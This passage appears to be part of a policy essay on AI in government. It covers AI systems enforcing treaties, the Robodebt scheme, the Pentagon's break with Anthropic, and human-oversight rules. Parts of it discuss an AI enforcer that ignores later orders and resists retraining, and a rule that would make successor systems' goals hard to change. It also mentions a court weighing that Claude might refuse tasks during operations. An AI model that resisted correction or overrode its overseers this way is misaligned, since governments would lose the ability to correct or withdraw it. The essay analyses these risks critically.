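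Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force. A treaty-following agent could in principle refuse to enforce such a treaty. But the rule doesn't mention economic or political pressure, which some states wanted to include when they negotiated the convention. If a country agreed to limit its AI because a rival had threatened to cut off its supply of chips, lawyers could argue for years about whether that was coercion or hard bargaining. An AI enforcer would enforce very little if it accepted every such complaint, but rejecting them all would favor the stronger side.

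A state that can make binding promises could also be pressured into making them. At present, if a rival asks for a permanent promise, a president can truthfully reply that no president can bind the next one. With a reliable AI enforcer, that would no longer be true, and the rival might threaten sanctions or war until the president signed.

Patell and Guest's strategy has a mild form of this problem, since the United States would limit itself partly because rivals might otherwise attack. They answer the objection that this concedes too much to adversaries by arguing that the United States would gain as well, because even a war it was likely to win would be extremely damaging. They also note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. This is a good defence of this particular concession, but Patell and Guest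 don't explain how a government could make one without encouraging further threats.

### Fighting before the deal becomes permanent

The prospect of a permanent agreement could make war more likely before the agreement begins. Suppose a country gets 1 unit of benefit a year from an unfair settlement and would get 3 from a fair one. It would lose 20 units by going to war and have an even chance of winning a fair settlement. Before subtracting that loss, war would gain it an average of 1 unit for each year the unfair terms would otherwise have lasted. If the country expects to renegotiate in ten years anyway, the average gain is 10, which is too little to justify fighting. If the settlement will last 50 years, the average gain is 50, and fighting looks worthwhile. The country becomes better off fighting once it expects the unfair terms to last more than 20 years.

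The numbers are invented, and the cost of a nuclear war could outweigh any gain. But governments have had this kind of worry about the future before. Hammond and colleagues mention the theory that fear of Russia's growing power helped lead Germany into the First World War, and that Germany might have had less reason to fight if Russia could have made a believable promise not to expand. A trusted enforcer could have made such a promise believable. Whether the technology prevented a war or provoked one could therefore depend on whether the terms were acceptable.

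In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, China considers war because it fears America is gaining a lead that China can never overcome. Patell and Guest think reassurance would be easier in reality because rivals would be less certain. A rival might doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will obtain one, or that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival gave each of these an independent 50% chance, it would put the overall danger at one in eight. Fairly little reassurance might then be enough to keep it from attacking.

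They also point out that reassurance may not need to be permanent. A rival that expects to catch up in ten years needs protection only until then. An agreement with an end date would give it less reason to attack before the deal took effect, though the other side might worry about what would happen when the date arrived.

A government's intentions can also change during that time, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. The next American president might be more aggressive, and even the current one might think differently after gaining overwhelming power. An enforcer that later leaders couldn't switch off would solve this, but only by taking that choice away from them.

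### Losing the way out

Governments now have several ways to deal with a treaty that no longer suits them. Most of these were used on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. In 1974 the two sides renegotiated it and cut the number of sites each could defend from two to one. In 1985 the Reagan administration reinterpreted it, claiming that it allowed tests of new technologies such as space-based lasers. Many senators objected, and the Clinton administration returned to the stricter reading in 1993. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice the treaty required, and the United States left the following June.

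Critics of the United States' withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 thought it made the world less safe. The day after the withdrawal, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement to reduce nuclear weapons. An AI enforcer that had kept the United States in the ABM Treaty might have prevented this. It would also have bound Americans to an agreement their government had made 30 years earlier with the Soviet Union, which no longer existed.

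Changing a treaty also lets governments correct mistakes. Two states might limit the number of chips in a data centre and then discover that new methods let a small number of chips train a dangerous model. The limit would no longer protect anyone, and might only hold back medical research. Human officials could agree to ignore it while they negotiated a new one. An AI enforcer that followed the original text exactly would keep punishing harmless work that exceeded the limit and would miss dangerous training that stayed within it.

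In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 enforces the treaty regardless of later orders or attempts to retrain it. If both governments came to regret the deal, they could change it only as its terms allowed. The institutions described in *AGI and Lock-in* could avoid this problem by leaving some decisions to member states, but the founders would have to choose well which ones to leave.

New versions of the enforcer would make the problem worse. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so Patell and Guest discuss a rule that each system may help to build a successor only if that successor has the same guarantee. They warn that this would mean deliberately making the systems' goals hard to change, whereas safety researchers generally want to be able to correct those goals. The same technique could preserve a badly chosen or malicious rule.

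An enforceable notice period might be a reasonable compromise. The enforcer could stop either state from leaving the agreement without warning but let it leave openly after a fixed time. The right length would depend on how quickly AI was advancing. Six months was enough in 2001, when the United States gave notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But in the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI systems think about 200 times as fast as people, so they do a century's worth of thinking in six months. At that speed, a rival could fall too far behind to catch up soon after the notice ran out. A longer period would give the rival more protection but make it harder to leave a bad agreement.

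### What engineering could solve

Proving that a chip runs a particular program is an engineering problem, and engineers can start from existing security hardware. Building an AI that faithfully follows a treaty is a research problem that may be solvable. Finding secret data centres is partly a technical problem and partly a political one, because governments would have to allow the searches. In *AI 2027*, engineers are already working on ways to enforce a deal in December 2027. But neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither fully trusts the technology to keep the other side honest, so they do nothing.

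An AI that enforced treaties well would still leave disputes over coercion, fairness and the right to leave, and could make them more serious. It would make threats more believable and give states more to gain from extorting promises. A state that accepts an unfair treaty today can hope to escape it later, but a perfect enforcer would remove that hope and give the state a stronger reason to fight before the system was switched on. Two rivals might therefore sensibly limit even an excellent enforcer to a narrow agreement with an end date, such as a five-year ban on attacking each other's power grids.

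## Whether governments can overrule the systems or withdraw them

A government can legally switch off its own software at any time, though a state may be unable to leave a treaty that an AI system enforces. In practice, governments have kept using systems after their own lawyers or ministers came to oppose their use. Reliance is reversible only if officials can overrule a bad answer and the government can also remove the whole system and still do the work.

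### What makes a system hard to give up

One obstacle is the loss of skill, and some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths that can turn into cancer. Before the clinics introduced it, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

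Some offices now discourage staff from working without AI. One US defence official said staff may not bring in work unless they have run it through AI at least once, a rule intended to make them learn a new skill (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But if the rule lasts long enough, the team will include people who have never done the work without AI.

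Staff save the prompts that work, automate the steps between programs, and learn which answers to double-check. Much of this is useless with another model. Competition between states also makes a system harder to withdraw, because a navy that takes its analysis system offline for three months has to assume that a rival navy will keep using its own.

Fear of blame can also discourage officials from overruling a system, because an official who overrules it and is wrong has to defend her own judgement, while one who follows it can point to the procedure. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested something similar in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), in which 2,000 American adults judged doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more leniently than those who rejected it.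 When it had recommended unusual care, participants were not similarly lenient towards doctors who rejected the advice. A benefits officer could reasonably expect her managers to judge her in the same way.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, used fixed rules rather than a language model. The government introduced it in the 2015 budget and hoped to recover about A$1.5 billion, according to SBS's *Отчет Королевской комиссии по схеме Robodebt* ("Royal Commission report on the Robodebt scheme"). The benefits agency, Centrelink, had long compared its records with the tax office's. When the two differed, staff would usually investigate and could ask an employer for pay records. Robodebt automated most of this work and left recipients to prove the agency wrong, sometimes about jobs that had ended years earlier.

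The error was in how the scheme used annual income. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for a longer period, so the scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. The scheme divides A$26,000 by 26 and gets earnings of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

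The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. The table uses simplified rules, under which the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | While working | While unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income the scheme assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit the scheme thought she was due | not claimed | A$100 |
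| False debt | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, she appears to owe A$5,850, although she reported her income correctly and received exactly what the law allowed. The scheme underestimates her income while she is working, but that doesn't offset the error, because she claimed no benefit in those months. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the problem, since every sum is correct.

Centrelink pursued nearly 500,000 people for unlawful debts, according to SBS. One of them, Nicole Hibberd-Smith, had started claiming benefits in 2016 after her husband died unexpectedly. She received a letter telling her to repay A$3,000 or face legal action. She sought help from a legal centre but gave up because of the waiting list, and borrowed the money to pay.

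The government had several chances to stop the scheme. In late 2014, before it began, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal to cabinet didn't mention the problem. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that an average could not prove a debt. Instead of appealing, which would have led to a more public ruling, the government accepted each decision for the person concerned and kept sending letters to everyone else. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, and the department left that advice in draft.

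The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, days before the Federal Court declared in a test case that a debt was unlawful. It later settled a claim by victims for A$112 million. A royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that Robodebt had been "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The scheme had kept going because the budget already counted on the savings, and anyone who stopped it would have had to explain both the missing money and the letters already sent. Each new batch of letters made this harder. No technical reason had kept it going. No supplier could withdraw it, no rival country had a faster one, and the agency's staff had recently done the work themselves.

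The people who started the scheme had less to fear. *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece in Independent Australia, notes that Scott Morrison, the minister who had proposed the scheme, became treasurer in 2015 and that Kathryn Campbell, a senior official involved, became head of the foreign ministry in 2021. Australia's anti-corruption commission questioned 39 witnesses in private and published a 445-page report on the affair in 2026. According to the article, the report all but exonerated Morrison and Campbell.

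### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to remove a system that many of its staff wanted to keep.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, replied that other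 suppliers had never raised these concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. The two limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The Pentagon had six months to phase them out.

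#### What replacement cost

Before the break, an official admitted that the Pentagon would struggle to replace Claude quickly because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which runs the Pentagon's data platform Maven, called installing another model simple. But officials had to remove each connection to Claude separately, and the replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network.

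The most detailed account of the disruption is a Reuters report, published by Air Force Times as *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Staff went back to searching some large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel, and developers expected to lose AI agents they had built to sift data. Palantir had used Anthropic's coding tool to build parts of Maven, so it had to rebuild some of its software. When Reuters first reported this in March, it could not establish how long the rebuilding would take, according to CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. There seems to be no published estimate of the total cost.

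Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to automate their work. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline.

Accounts differ on how the Pentagon's transition away from Claude ended. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago". But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. The Pentagon said on 5 October that it had stopped, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company,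 BBC told*. A week later, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Palantir's technology chief saw no operational impact. Michael and Palantir both had reasons to make the change sound easy, while some of the BBC's sources were contractors who specialise in AI and may have had reasons to make it sound hard.

The withdrawal took 220 days by the Pentagon's account, more than five weeks longer than planned. Michael said military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster, so the department may have lost little by switching. The change was possible but far too slow for a crisis, and during a war the Pentagon kept using a product it had officially called a danger to national security.

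The dispute only partly supports the warning that suppliers will gain power over governments. Anthropic did not cut the Pentagon off, and it repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier. The government made most of the threats, which it could do because Anthropic is an American company. A small country that relied on the same model would have no equivalent of the Defense Production Act to use against the company.

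#### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged their use in separate courts. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. It also found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify.

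On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think this law required hostile intent, and that it was enough that Claude might refuse a task during an operation. The court relied partly on an occasion when Claude refused questions from researchers at a government agency, although the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and the problem was later resolved. The dissenting judge thought the law did require hostile intent.

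On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that, until Anthropic wins, contractors who use its models in government work risk breaching their contracts.

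### Bans and compulsory review

Banning AI from writing certain documents addresses the loss of skill, because staff have to keep writing. It may also keep invented facts out of official papers. Ireland's departments have tried several versions, which ministers described to parliament in replies reported by The Irish Times:

| Department | Rule |
|---|---|
| Agriculture | No AI for policy documents, speeches, parliamentary answers or other official documents |
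| Health | No generative AI for official work without an approved business case |
| Public Expenditure | AI for background research, but not for text that goes into government memos, speeches or parliamentary answers |
| Transport | No AI for parliamentary answers, but first drafts of some other documents allowed |
| Children | AI drafts allowed with human oversight and disclosure |

The replies describe the rules but provide no evidence that staff follow them or that they improve the documents. The Public Expenditure rule also leaves a large gap, because a model that does the background research can omit the best option even if an official writes every word of the memo. Banning the use of AI for background research would prevent that, but it would also give up one of the more promising uses of AI in government.

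Compulsory human review is supposed to catch individual mistakes. In its guidance, the British government asks for "meaningful human control at the right stage", according to the OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI*.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 such policies. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some give staff the power to overrule the system, and others call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that reviewers mostly cannot do what these policies require, because people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. The policies can then do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When the system fails, the blame falls on the caseworker who approved the result instead of the managers who bought it.

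Before agencies use an algorithm, he wants them to show that it suits the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed reviewers can catch its mistakes. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to allow it.

Green's criticism of most rules is convincing, but "cannot" is too strong. In the aircraft experiments on automation bias, military cadets rejected most of the wrong advice when they could see the evidence against it. An official who sees only a benefit calculation and a button marked "approve" has much less chance of spotting wrong advice. Testing the reviewers, as Green proposes, would show which of these situations an office is closer to.

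Reviewers may also recognise a mistake but have no power to correct it. Australia uses an algorithm to decide how much support older people get at home. In October 2026 the federal ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that assessors could not change its result even when they thought it was clinically wrong, according to UA.News's summary of a Guardian report. Since July, assessors have been able to refer such cases to the health department, but Anderson doubts this is enough and wants the law to let them correct mistakes themselves. Even then, whether assessors used the power might depend on who would be blamed for a generous decision.

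### Logs and disclosure

Logs let investigators find out what a system did, and disclosure lets the people affected challenge it. Both address the kind of failure that kept Robodebt going, in which thousands of people had similar false debts but each dealt with theirs alone. If the government had published its method for calculating debts and the tribunal rulings against it, a welfare group could have shown much earlier that the cases had a common cause.

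A duty to disclose appears easy to ignore. Australia's information commissioner checked the websites and public statements of 23 agencies legally allowed to automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only four (17%) disclosed doing so. Nine others mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. Some of the agencies may not have automated anything, since the review covered those with permission to do so. But one agency that said it never used AI without human oversight calculated fees automatically in its online portal. It may not have regarded the fee calculator as AI, which is a good reason for disclosure rules to cover simple programs too.

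The Robodebt inquiry had recommended clear explanations of automated decisions more than two years earlier. Anderson found that the department responsible for the home-care algorithm had not carried out the inquiry's recommendations on transparency either. Disclosure may well help people challenge bad decisions, but Australia has not yet tested it properly.

### A second model, a drill and a way out of the contract

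A second supplier protects a government if the first one leaves, raises its price or falls behind. Michael told Vincent that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model, whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon now uses several models. The long transition is good evidence that a government needs an alternative in place before a dispute begins, but it doesn't show that the new arrangement will work any better.

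A contract with a second supplier is also not enough if nobody uses its model. Staff learn a model's typical mistakes through experience, and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worries that after a switch people will look for Claude's errors and miss the new model's, Scientific American reports. An office could avoid this by giving the second model a tenth of its routine work. Comparing the two models' answers might also reveal mistakes, though not ones both models make.

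Drills without the AI system address lost skills more directly. Twice a year, a consultation unit could turn off its AI tools for a week and see whether it still met its deadlines. The naval staff looking for the missing patrol boat could plot radar tracks by hand within a time limit. Britain's closure of Redbox did not test this, because officials moved to other AI tools.

Aviation research provides some evidence on what a drill should cover. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator and turned off various automatic systems. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. For a ministry, the equivalent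 skills would be noticing a missing option or a doubtful source, so a drill that tested only whether staff could write a memo would probably be too easy. Governments do not seem to have published results from such drills.

Contracts can require a supplier to give notice before it withdraws, help with the move, and hand over prompts and records in a form that another product can use. They can also limit price rises. The notice period has to be longer than the time needed to replace the system, so a standard 90 days would have been of little use to the Pentagon. Handover terms would also have had limited effect in that case, because Anthropic had already offered to help and much of the delay came from security reviews and rebuilding software.

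Terms on how a government may use a model are more contentious. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" terms in all its AI contracts. This stops suppliers from overruling officials, but it also removes limits that might protect citizens from those officials. Changing suppliers did not settle the question. According to Scientific American, OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's demand within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, then added surveillance limits after a public and internal backlash.

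Seventeen former national security officials, including Jake Sullivan, asked the appeals court in October to reconsider its ruling. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get the company excluded. The Pentagon could answer that elected leaders and the courts, not a software company, should decide what the armed forces may do. That argument is strong where a law clearly covers the use, but weaker where AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that lawmakers never considered, because "any lawful use" then includes anything they have not yet prohibited.
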